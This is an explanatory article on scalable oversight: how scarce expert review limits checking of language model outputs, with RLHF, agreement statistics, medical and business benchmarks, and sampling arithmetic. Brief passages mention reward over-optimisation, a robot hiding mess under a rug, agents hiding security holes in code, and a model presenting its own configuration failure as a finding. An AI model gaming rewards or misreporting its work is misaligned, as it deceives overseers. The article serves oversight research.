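# Scalable oversight: how limited human labour constrains checking of high-stakes language model outputs

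## Why human checking is the scarce resource

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems well when qualified human judgement is scarce, either because the systems produce too many outputs to read or because the outputs are too hard to judge. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a reply to a patient, a court filing, a proof or a change to a bank's software within minutes. A doctor, lawyer, mathematician or programmer may need far longer to confirm that the draft is right. An output is high-stakes if an undetected error in it would cause serious harm. Expert review is the reading and judging of an output by a person qualified in the subject. The review budget is the number of outputs the available reviewers can cover, or the number of hours they can spend reading.

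### Where people judge a model's work

People judge a model's outputs during training, during evaluation before release, and when someone uses a particular output.

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a large body of text, without any human judgement of quality. This makes it fluent and teaches it many facts, but at this stage its output often goes off topic when it is given a question. Developers then need a signal that tells good answers from bad ones. A program can supply that signal for arithmetic or for code that must pass a test, but no such program exists for most advice, explanation and argument, so developers turn to people.

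The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers more like those that scored well.

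The reward model turns comparisons into scores by a simple rule. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to one prompt. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by two points, the probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. When a contractor ranks four answers, the ranking provides six pairs for training. Once trained, the reward model can grade as many answers as the computers can produce, without anyone reading them.

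This worked well enough that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the scores are a proxy for the contractors' preferences, and a contractor who cannot tell a safe dose from a dangerous one can only reward the answer that reads better. The proxy is also imperfect. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, warns of over-optimisation, in which a model learns to score well in ways that people would not endorse. A familiar example is a tendency to give long answers.

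RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgement from another AI model costs less than a cent. Human labels also become less useful over time, because comparisons work best when the answers come from a model closely related to the one being trained. A typical contract with a data supplier runs for about six weeks, and buyers must book weeks ahead for people who can judge mathematics or code. The leading laboratories use both human and AI labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased in the same direction.

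To measure how good a finished model is before release, developers need gold labels, which are judgements careful enough to be treated as correct when scoring everything else. An automated judge, a language model that grades another model's output, can do much of the scoring cheaply, but according to Lambert, people still have to create the benchmarks and the ground truth. Researchers also probe the trained model for unwanted behaviour, sometimes with help from a chat assistant, as *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding* describes.

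After release, the question narrows to whether a particular reply may go to a particular patient. The law sometimes expects a person to be able to answer it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that their human overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observe in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Article 14 leaves the necessary depth of understanding vague.

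Sparse human checking does less harm in training than in deployment. A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so a single mistaken one shifts it only slightly, and the others counteract the error. In deployment, a mistaken reply that nobody checks reaches the user uncorrected. A method that makes a few labels suffice for a whole training run may therefore do little for the person who receives a particular output.

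### Two shortages under one name

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the phrase "scalable oversight" to AI safety. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot whose designers want it to maximise how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. The designers can measure this, but an inspection takes too long to repeat for every training attempt, so they rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on visible dirt may learn to push the mess under a rug. The paper describes the designers as having a "limited oversight budget" and asks how they can make the most of it.

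"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gave the problem a testable form, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is evaluated on all of them. The paper suggested a first experiment that would reveal the reward on a random 10% of attempts in a simple control task and test whether the system still learned nearly as fast as when it saw every reward. In a version meant to use fewer rewards, the learner requests the reward on the attempts where it would be most informative.

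Six years later Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave the phrase a different centre. For them the problem is how to supervise an AI that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task calls for. The price of a judgement recedes, and the worry becomes whether the supervisor can judge at all. Their illustration is a group of people without medical training who must get sound medical advice out of a model that has absorbed more research than any clinician, along with a good deal of outdated and debunked material. They may not consult a doctor. (The experiment they ran used exam questions and reading tests instead.)

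Later writers have tended to conflate the two. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with the question of how to supervise systems more capable than their evaluators, which is closer to the 2022 definition. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, defines scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, without mentioning people. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes the high cost of frequent human evaluation from the difficulty people have in evaluating some complex behaviour.

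In a 2024 summary of its work, Google DeepMind's safety team said it preferred the term "amplified oversight" for what others call scalable oversight. The team meant supervision of any single situation that comes as close as possible to that of a person who fully understood why the system produced its output. The team noted that this does not necessarily include coping with large numbers of situations, which monitoring must do. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set a more exact standard: feedback on one input and its output should be as good as that of a person who understood all the system's reasons and had unlimited ability to reflect. The new name has not ended the confusion, as Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who also worked on the 2025 paper, treated the two terms as synonyms in a 2024 essay on helping human raters.

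A shortage of reviewers' time and a shortage of ability need different remedies. More doctors would solve the problem for a hospital with too many routine letters to read, but more mathematicians of the same ability may not help with a proof that uses ideas none of them can follow. Many real cases lie between these two. Shah and colleagues imagine a contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers could check if they had a very long time. If a second AI system pointed to a flaw in a few particular lines, the lawyers could quickly judge whether the flaw was real.

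Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI will produce more than humans can check well before its output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They write about AI laboratories, where models already produce most new code. Their case is strong there because engineers could understand much of that code if they had time to read it. It is less certain to hold in fields where a single output can occupy a specialist for weeks.

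### Quality of oversight against human time

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the central case is a system taking many actions, any one of which people would eventually understand if they investigated it for long enough. The aim is then to achieve the same quality of oversight with less human time, or higher quality with the same time. A developer has to decide how much labour to spend on each action, and that determines how subtle a fault the reviewers can catch.

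The discussion below the essay gives the example of an AI agent that submits a change to a codebase. To tell whether the change is good or hides a security hole, a reviewer has to know its purpose, the code around it and the tests the agent added, and may want to read the full record of the agent's actions. A reviewer who spent two days on this would catch different faults from one who spent ten minutes.

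Shlegeris grants that some actions could be so subtle that examining one would use up a project's entire budget, which makes checking them impossible in practice. But he expects the early dangerous systems to be only modestly more capable than people, so reviewers could detect their harmful actions with full effort but would miss them with the effort available in practice. Whether he is right depends partly on whether a model's reasons can be put into words. Shah and colleagues point out that a system may act on statistical patterns that have no short verbal justification, in which case spending more hours on its explanation would not help a reviewer much.

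A team may produce enough judgements in total but produce them too late. An agent that must wait for approval before a risky step sits idle, and training that updates the model continuously works less well when labels lag behind.

### A worked example

Suppose a service produces 10,000 high-stakes outputs a day, 3% of them contain a serious error, a careful check of each output takes 20 minutes, and five experts each spend eight hours a day checking. These numbers are all assumptions, but 20 minutes is realistic for long documents. Bowman and colleagues estimate that just reading a story of about 5,000 words takes 15 to 30 minutes.

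The five experts have 40 hours in total, enough to check 120 of the day's 10,000 outputs, or 1.2%, at 20 minutes each. Checking all of them would take 3,333 hours and 417 experts. The day's outputs contain 300 serious errors, and a random sample of 120 will contain 3.6 on average. Even if the experts find and correct every error in their sample, about 296 will remain. The residual error, the share of outputs still wrong after all checking, falls from 3% to 2.96%, and removing each serious error takes about 11 hours of expert time.

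The table varies one or two assumptions at a time and keeps the generous one that the experts miss nothing in what they read.

| Arrangement | Outputs read | Serious errors removed | Serious errors left | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts, random selection, 20 minutes each | 120 | 3.6 | 296.4 | 2.96% |
| Ten experts, or five who need only 10 minutes | 240 | 7.2 | 292.8 | 2.93% |
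| Five experts, a screen that picks outputs of which 30% are wrong | 120 | 36 | 264 | 2.64% |
| Five experts, a screen that picks only wrong outputs | 120 | 120 | 180 | 1.80% |
| The same perfect screen, 8 minutes each | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0% |

Doubling the number of experts catches few additional errors. Screening the documents first helps much more. If a screen raises the error rate among the documents the experts read from 3% to 30%, they find ten times as many errors per hour. But even a perfect screen leaves 180 of the 300 errors uncaught, because the experts can read only 120 documents. To catch more, they must read faster or hand part of the checking to someone or something else.

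The same arithmetic fits in one line:

residual error = p − (n/N) × q × c

Here p is the share of all outputs that have a serious error, N is the number produced and n is the number read. Of the outputs read, q is the share that have a serious error, and c is the share of those errors that the reader catches. If outputs are selected at random, q equals p. Real readers miss some errors, so c is below 1. If c were 80%, the first row of the table would show 2.9 errors removed instead of 3.6.

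### Five economies

Reviewers who cannot read everything can economise in five ways, alone or in combination.

- They can sample, reading a random share of the outputs to estimate how often the rest are wrong.
- They can escalate, accepting an automated verdict on most outputs and sending the doubtful or dangerous ones to a person.
- They can get assistance from an AI system that points out possible flaws, so that each reading takes less time or catches more.
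- They can decompose the work, splitting a long output into small claims or steps that a person can check separately.
- They can automate the check, handing it to a reward model, an automated judge, a test suite or a program that verifies proofs.

In the formula, escalation raises q, while assistance and decomposition aim to raise n or c. Automation applies to the outputs that no person opens. Sampling removes almost no errors directly, as the first row of the table shows, but it can reveal whether the error rate is 3% or 0.3%. A manager needs to know this before choosing among the other methods.

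Bridgers and colleagues, drawing on work at Google DeepMind, describe two ways to combine human and AI judgement. One gives human raters an AI assistant. The other is a hybrid that combines human and AI verdicts by predicting who will judge better, perhaps based on confidence. Both depend on knowing when the AI is the more reliable judge. A rater who trusts the assistant too little wastes its help, while one who relies on it too much accepts its mistakes and does worse than a rater with no assistant.

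Experts have to make gold labels to find out which of these is happening and to measure how many errors a screen misses. They do this in the same 40 hours they have for checking flagged documents. If they spend a quarter of the day testing the screen, they can check 90 flagged documents instead of 120.

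## Measurements of expert reviewers: agreement, errors and cost

The worked example mostly assumed that experts catch every serious error in what they read. Researchers can seldom test that directly, because counting an expert's mistakes requires a judgement better than the expert's own. Instead, they usually measure how often two experts who read the same output separately reach the same verdict.

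### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two readers give the same verdict. It flatters the readers when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two doctors grade 100 model-written replies to patients as safe or unsafe. Both call 85 replies safe, both call 5 unsafe, and they split over the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90%. But each doctor calls 90% of the replies safe, and two doctors who handed out verdicts at random in that proportion would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa is the share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement that the readers covered:

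kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each doctor had called only half the replies safe, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The lower figure is more informative here because, of the 15 replies that at least one doctor called unsafe, both doctors called only five unsafe.

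The F1 score suits comparisons that treat one reader's verdicts as the truth. It combines precision, the share of flagged problems that are real, with recall, the share of real problems that are flagged, and is high only when both are high. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so a grader cannot score well by always giving the most common verdict.

### The price of a checked question

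An early attempt to get reliable answers to hard questions shows how much expert labour they take. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) built GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, partly for scalable oversight experiments. People who had or were studying for a doctorate wrote the questions. Two other experts in the same field then tried each one, as did three skilled people from other fields. Those from other fields could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average, and they got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

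The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after setting aside answers they later recognised as clear mistakes. Even with that adjustment, and after six people had worked on a question, an expert in the right field failed to match the answer key about a quarter of the time. Some of these mismatches were expert errors, but others may have been errors in the key.

GPQA has short answers that a program can mark. For advice and analysis, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an output. Experts write the rubric once, and a language model can then apply it to any number of outputs. If a rubric takes an hour to write and an expert needs 20 minutes to grade an answer by hand, the rubric saves time from the fourth answer on, provided the model grades as well as the expert would. Developers also use rubric scores as a reward in training, where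 a grader's mistakes can affect what the model learns.

### HealthBench

The best-documented case is HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote criteria for judging the reply in each conversation. For example, a criterion might be that the reply tells the patient to seek emergency care, or that it recommends an unsafe dose. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets, and the points for those criteria add up to a score.

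To check whether the grader was reliable, OpenAI had physicians make the same yes-or-no decisions on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. These verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, a reply and a criterion. Nearly every case had exactly two reviewers, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

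Much of the physicians' 77.5% agreement could be due to chance. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random in that proportion would agree on about 65% of cases. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, lower than that of the two imaginary doctors.

GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with the physicians' at a macro F1 of 0.709. Physicians' agreement with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The model therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This supports using it to save physicians' time, but agreement between physicians is a modest standard, and neither figure measures how often the verdicts were medically right.

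Borgohain and Mariathas found that removing the votes of seven unusually harsh or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A physician's general leniency explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the medicine itself was unsettled, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, almost the same as where nothing was uncertain. A developer can therefore avoid some disagreement by giving reviewers more information about the patient, though these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

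Predicting which cases physicians will disagree on would also help a manager decide which ones need a second physician. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model using such features would identify the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

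No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. Such inconsistency is common in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same slide again repeated their earlier diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline category.

In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two separate groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions about the same model answers. A GPT-5.1 judge reached a macro F1 of 0.78 against one group and 0.74 against the other. The sharpest disagreements between physicians often concerned answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should go to hospital. A careful reader can reasonably mark such an answer either way, though it may leave the patient unsure when to go.

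*MedRealMM* (2026) separates criteria for what an answer should contain from criteria for what it should avoid. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between a GPT-5 judge and physicians was 0.92 on what to avoid but only 0.77 on what to include. Part of the gap may arise because agreement is easy when most answers are free of a given fault. Omissions are still the more worrying weakness, because a reader has to know what an answer should contain to notice what is missing. In the same benchmark, physicians who had time to deliberate wrote better answers than the strongest model, and better answers than physicians had given in ordinary online consultations, so the value of an expert's judgement depends partly on the time available.

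### When the rubric leaves the winner open

A rubric can list sensible criteria and still not determine which of two answers is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested what automated judges do in such cases. In an example from the paper, two replies answer a question about getting to a campus. One names two ways of travelling and their cost, while the other recommends a single option in a few words. The first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the criteria about options and cost carry more weight, and the result reverses if the criteria about brevity and a clear choice do.

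Pan and colleagues gave six language model judges the exact result on each of five criteria, so the judges did not have to read the answers. They told the judges to withhold a verdict whenever each answer was better on some criterion, and not to count which answer won on more criteria. With their reasoning mode off, the judges still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, 577 of these choices stayed the same. In all 577, the judge had picked the answer that won on more criteria, as the forbidden counting rule would.

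Switching on reasoning nearly eliminated this error, with three models breaking the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. But models cannot work out by reasoning a priority that the experts never wrote down. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged full answers using a rubric with no guidance on trade-offs, it chose a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

In a medical or legal rubric, an assumption of that kind might decide, for example, whether completeness outweighs the risk of alarming a patient. The experts can settle this in advance with little effort by assigning weights, as the physicians did with HealthBench's points. The judge's verdict is then traceable, though it may still differ from a particular expert's. Pan and colleagues showed such a difference using human ratings alone. A simple rule that used a person's own scores on each criterion contradicted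 that person's overall preference in 0.6% of comparisons. When they replaced those scores with the average of other people's, the rule contradicted the person's preference in 28.8%.

### EuroExec: five hours for six answers

Published figures for expert time per item are rare. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) give some of the clearest in *EuroExec*. Their company, Sovrano AI, recruited 47 people with business experience in Europe, who wrote 413 questions from cases they had worked on, such as whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. Each question had a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer must do. Six models answered each question, and two experts graded every answer separately. They filled in the checklist, scored five general qualities, such as reasoning, from 1 to 5, and ranked the six answers.

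An expert needed about five hours to grade the six answers to a question, or 50 minutes per answer. With two readers for each of 413 questions, that comes to more than 4,000 hours. Sovrano paid a fixed monthly stipend based on early-career professional salaries in each expert's country, so the cost per answer can't be calculated directly from the hours. More senior reviewers would cost more.

Despite the time they spent, the experts agreed only weakly. The correlation between two readers' general marks was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On the checklists it was 0.52, because specific requirements left less room for personal taste. For example, one expert's five general marks for the memo one model wrote for the grocery chain averaged 4.2 and the other's averaged 1.8, but they credited it with 2 and 1.5 of the 8 checklist items.

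The disagreement mattered much less when averaged over many questions. Arnal and colleagues calculated that 100 questions would have been enough to rank the six models with statistical confidence. That would have taken roughly 1,000 hours instead of 4,000. A buyer choosing between models therefore needs far less expert reading than a manager who must decide whether one particular memo is sound.

The experts judged that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks. For 33 questions, the expert who wrote the question also wrote an answer, which other experts graded without knowing its origin. They counted 92.4% of these answers as solved, against 39.4% for Fable 5 on the same questions. The comparison favours the humans, since each had also written the checklist for their question and had rewritten the question until a weaker model could satisfy no more than 60% of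 the checklist. The gap in general marks was smaller, with 4.33 for the humans and 4.04 for Fable 5.

Arnal and colleagues then had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade everything in the experts' place, and it ranked the six models in the same order. Its general marks were more extreme, averaging 4.54 for Fable 5 against the experts' 4.14, and 2.72 for the weakest model against their 3.04. Its checklist scores were lower than the experts' for every model, by less than a point for Fable 5 and by more than ten points for the weakest. Someone who used its marks to decide which answers were good enough to send would have set the cutoff in the wrong place. A small set of expert labels can correct this kind of bias.

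The AI judge's rankings matched an individual expert's better than two experts' rankings matched each other. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread of the judge's marks, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because their measure depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the marks does not change. A likelier cause is consistency, since a judge with little random variation will match a noisy reader better than a second noisy reader does. Borgohain and Mariathas explain a similar result in medicine this way, and they warn against reading it as superior judgement.

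### When the answer key is wrong

The accuracy of a gold label depends on the expert who made it. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from leading specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The researchers asked for numerical answers that nobody could guess, partly to avoid using an AI judge, which would have been another source of error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

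Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong than in their final count. When they went back to the specialists who had supplied the problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

An uncorrected answer key would have made the model look worse than it was, and a developer who trained on it would have rewarded wrong answers. Someone found the errors by rechecking the key after a strong model's answers differed from it. An error that the model shared would not have prompted a recheck. Shared errors are unlikely when a specialist and a model work independently and the answer is an unguessable number, but some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so their answers were not fully independent of the models'.

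Faulty benchmarks also occur outside physics. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published reviews of other people's benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge another four.

Experts were right to object to the models' work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing a chart or planning a study. Each model had one attempt at each task, with about as much context as a new employee would get. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks if a person had submitted it.

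Some of the faults were easy to overlook. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who checked only the prose could have missed the error, which was visible in the experiment's set-up.

The models released since have not closed the gap. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

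The physicists could settle their disputes by redoing a calculation, but no calculation can settle whether a chart is cluttered or an experiment is uninformative. Epoch bases those judgments on its staff's experience and partly on house style. When a strong model and an expert disagree, it is worth paying the expert to look again, but the disagreement alone does not show who is right.

### What a second and third reader add

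The obvious way to catch errors that one reader misses is to add another reader. Suppose each reader catches 80% of serious errors, and an error is corrected if any reader spots it. If readers miss errors independently, 4% of serious errors (0.2 × 0.2) remain with two readers and 0.8% with three.

Readers with the same training may instead share a blind spot. Suppose 15% of the errors are of a kind that none of them would notice, perhaps a drug interaction discovered since they qualified. A reader who catches 80% of all errors must then be catching about 94% of the detectable ones. A second reader catches most of the detectable errors that the first missed, but no number of such readers can catch more than 85% of the total.

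The table applies both assumptions to the five experts in the worked example, who can do 120 readings a day. A screen selects the outputs they read, and 30% of those contain a serious error.

| Readers per output | Outputs covered | Share of errors caught, independent misses | Errors caught per day | Share caught, shared blind spot | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 120 | 80% | 28.8 | 80% | 28.8 |
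| Two | 60 | 96% | 17.3 | 84.7% | 15.2 |
| Three | 40 | 99.2% | 11.9 | 85.0% | 10.2 |

Having two experts read every output halves the number they get through, so they catch fewer errors in a day, even when their misses are independent. A second reading makes sense where one missed error would be disastrous, or for gold labels, on which many later judgements depend. If both readers miss the same kinds of error, a third similar reader adds almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on someone with different training, such as a pharmacist to read after the doctor.

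More readers also raise more false alarms. If three independent readers each wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs, at least one of them will flag about 14%. Requiring a majority to flag an output reduces false alarms but catches fewer errors. If each reader catches 80% of errors, a majority vote catches about 90%, compared with about 99% when one reader's flag is enough.

For marks on a scale, the usual tool is the Spearman–Brown formula. If two single readers' marks have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate panels of k readers should have a correlation of

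k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Arnal and colleagues found a single-reader reliability of 0.29 for general marks, which gives a calculated reliability of 0.45 for panels of two and 0.55 for panels of three. For checklists, the single-reader figure of 0.52 rises to 0.68 and 0.76. Reaching 0.8, a common target, would take ten readers using general marks but only four using checklists. At 50 minutes a reading, each answer would need more than eight hours of expert time with general marks and a little over three with checklists. Writing a good checklist may therefore raise reliability more than hiring several more readers.

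The formula counts everything the readers have in common as signal, including their shared mistakes. In the table's blind-spot example, two readers whose misses are independent reach the same verdict on 68% of outputs with a serious error, while two who share the blind spot do so on 91%. An agreement study would rate the second pair much higher, although the individual readers in both pairs are right equally often. To tell the pairs apart, a researcher needs evidence from outside the group of readers, such as what later happened to the patient, errors planted in the text beforehand, or a calculation that someone can rerun.

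## Statistical theory: how far a few expert labels can go

A careful expert verdict can take minutes to hours, so it is useful to know how few verdicts are enough. Statistical theory gives the number needed to detect that a system sometimes fails and to estimate how often it fails. The theory mostly treats the expert's verdict as correct, so where experts disagree, the real uncertainty is larger than the formulas give.

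### How many outputs to read before a fault appears

Suppose a fraction f of a system's outputs are faulty, and a reader picks outputs at random. Each one is sound with probability 1 − f, so n outputs are all sound with probability (1 − f)^n. The reader therefore meets at least one fault with probability

p = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

Solving for n, with ln as the natural logarithm, gives the number of outputs to read for a chosen chance p of detection:

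n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f).

Bodkin and colleagues published sample sizes of this kind for comprehension audits, which are interviews that test whether staff understand the AI-written work they approved. For a 99% chance of detection, the formula gives 16.01 at a failure rate of 25% and 89.8 at 5%, which round up to their figures of 17 and 90. The table extends the calculation to rarer faults. Its last column assumes the five experts from the worked example, who read 120 outputs a day.

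| Failure rate | Readings for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance | Days of work for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 | 38 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,025 | 46,050 | 384 |

Checking for a harmful error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would take the five experts 384 working days. In that time the service would send out 3.84 million outputs. About 384 of these would contain the error, and the experts would see four or five of those. For rare errors, the workload is inversely proportional to the error rate.

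A sample of n outputs with no faults puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Statisticians usually set this limit at the highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of finding no faults, which is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). After 120 readings with no faults, the limit is 2.5%. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for counting the records in a collection that match a description, uses a 10% chance instead. When its sample contains no match, the system can show "fewer than" some number rather than a misleading zero.

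A count of zero failures is easy to misread, because the sample may be too small to contain any. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model's tools failed at random at set rates, with 50 trials in each run at the rarer rates. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a run of 50 trials has a 99.5% chance of containing no failure. The first analysis found no tool failures in any of the 90 runs at the three rarest rates because the runs were too short.

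*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to tests in which people try to provoke harmful replies. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and 520 prompts produce none. That result has a 59% chance at the higher rate and a 77% chance at the lower one. A tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 44% chance. Lowering that to 9% would take about 4,600 prompts with no harmful replies.

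### What random selection contributes

If experts read 120 of a day's 10,000 outputs and find four faulty, their labels alone prove only that between 4 and 9,884 are faulty, because the 9,880 unread outputs could all be sound or all be faulty. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive bounds of this kind in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* to separate what the labels establish from what the sampling adds. Only random selection makes it unlikely that the unread outputs differ greatly from those the experts read.

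The detection formula also assumes that the sampled outputs fail independently. Suppose 90 outputs come from nine templates, ten from each, and each template's outputs are either all sound or all faulty. Reading all 90 then reveals no more than reading one from each template. At a 5% failure rate, the chance of finding a fault is 37%, compared with 99% for 90 independent outputs.

The formula also doesn't account for readers who overlook faults. A reader who catches 80% of faults effectively sees a failure rate of 0.8 × f, so a 5% rate requires 113 readings instead of 90.

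### Looking where faults are likelier

A cue that points to likely faults can greatly shorten the search. If a screen could pick out outputs in which the 1-in-10,000 error occurred once in 100, the experts would need 459 readings for a 99% chance of seeing it, which is less than four days' work. Bodkin and colleagues also recommend risk cues where failures are uncommon, but they want auditors to choose some cases at random to track trends.

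A sample chosen by risk can't be used to estimate the overall error rate unless the analyst weights it. Suppose a screen flags 1% of outputs, and experts read 60 flagged outputs and 60 others. They find 18 faults among the flagged outputs and one among the rest, so the raw error rate is 16%. But unflagged outputs make up 99% of the total, so the weighted estimate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 1.7%, or about 2%. Most of that 2% comes from a single unflagged fault, which makes the estimate very uncertain. The screen helped the experts find faults quickly, but they still don't know how many it misses.

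Developers can use the same principle when they generate test outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws outputs from a second model, chosen to produce harmful ones more often. It then weights each output by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the second model was. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model itself. It pauses generation at intervals and moves the sampling budget to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in the rare event. Both techniques reduce the number of outputs a developer has to generate, but a person or an automated judge must still decide which ones are harmful. The tail-risk paper uses an automated judge, whose mistakes carry over into the estimate.

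A model's stated confidence can also guide sampling, even if the model is overconfident. Choi and colleagues simulated expert checks of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with a known answer key, on which the model scored 80.5%. They grouped the answers by confidence and drew 200 in total. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample of 200. An ordinary random sample would need roughly a quarter more labels to match that. Taking equal numbers from every group gave an error of 4.6 points, because too many labels went to small groups.

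### Why a judge's average is biased

An automated judge can grade every output, so its average verdict has almost no sampling error. But if the judge makes mistakes, the average is still wrong, and more verdicts do not correct it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. With this judge, a model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%. The judge overestimates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates any model above it.

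The bias is severe when errors are rare. In the worked example, 300 of 10,000 outputs contain a serious error. The same judge would flag 210 of those 300, along with 970 of the 9,700 sound outputs. A manager who used the judge's average without correcting it would estimate the error rate at 11.8% instead of 3%.

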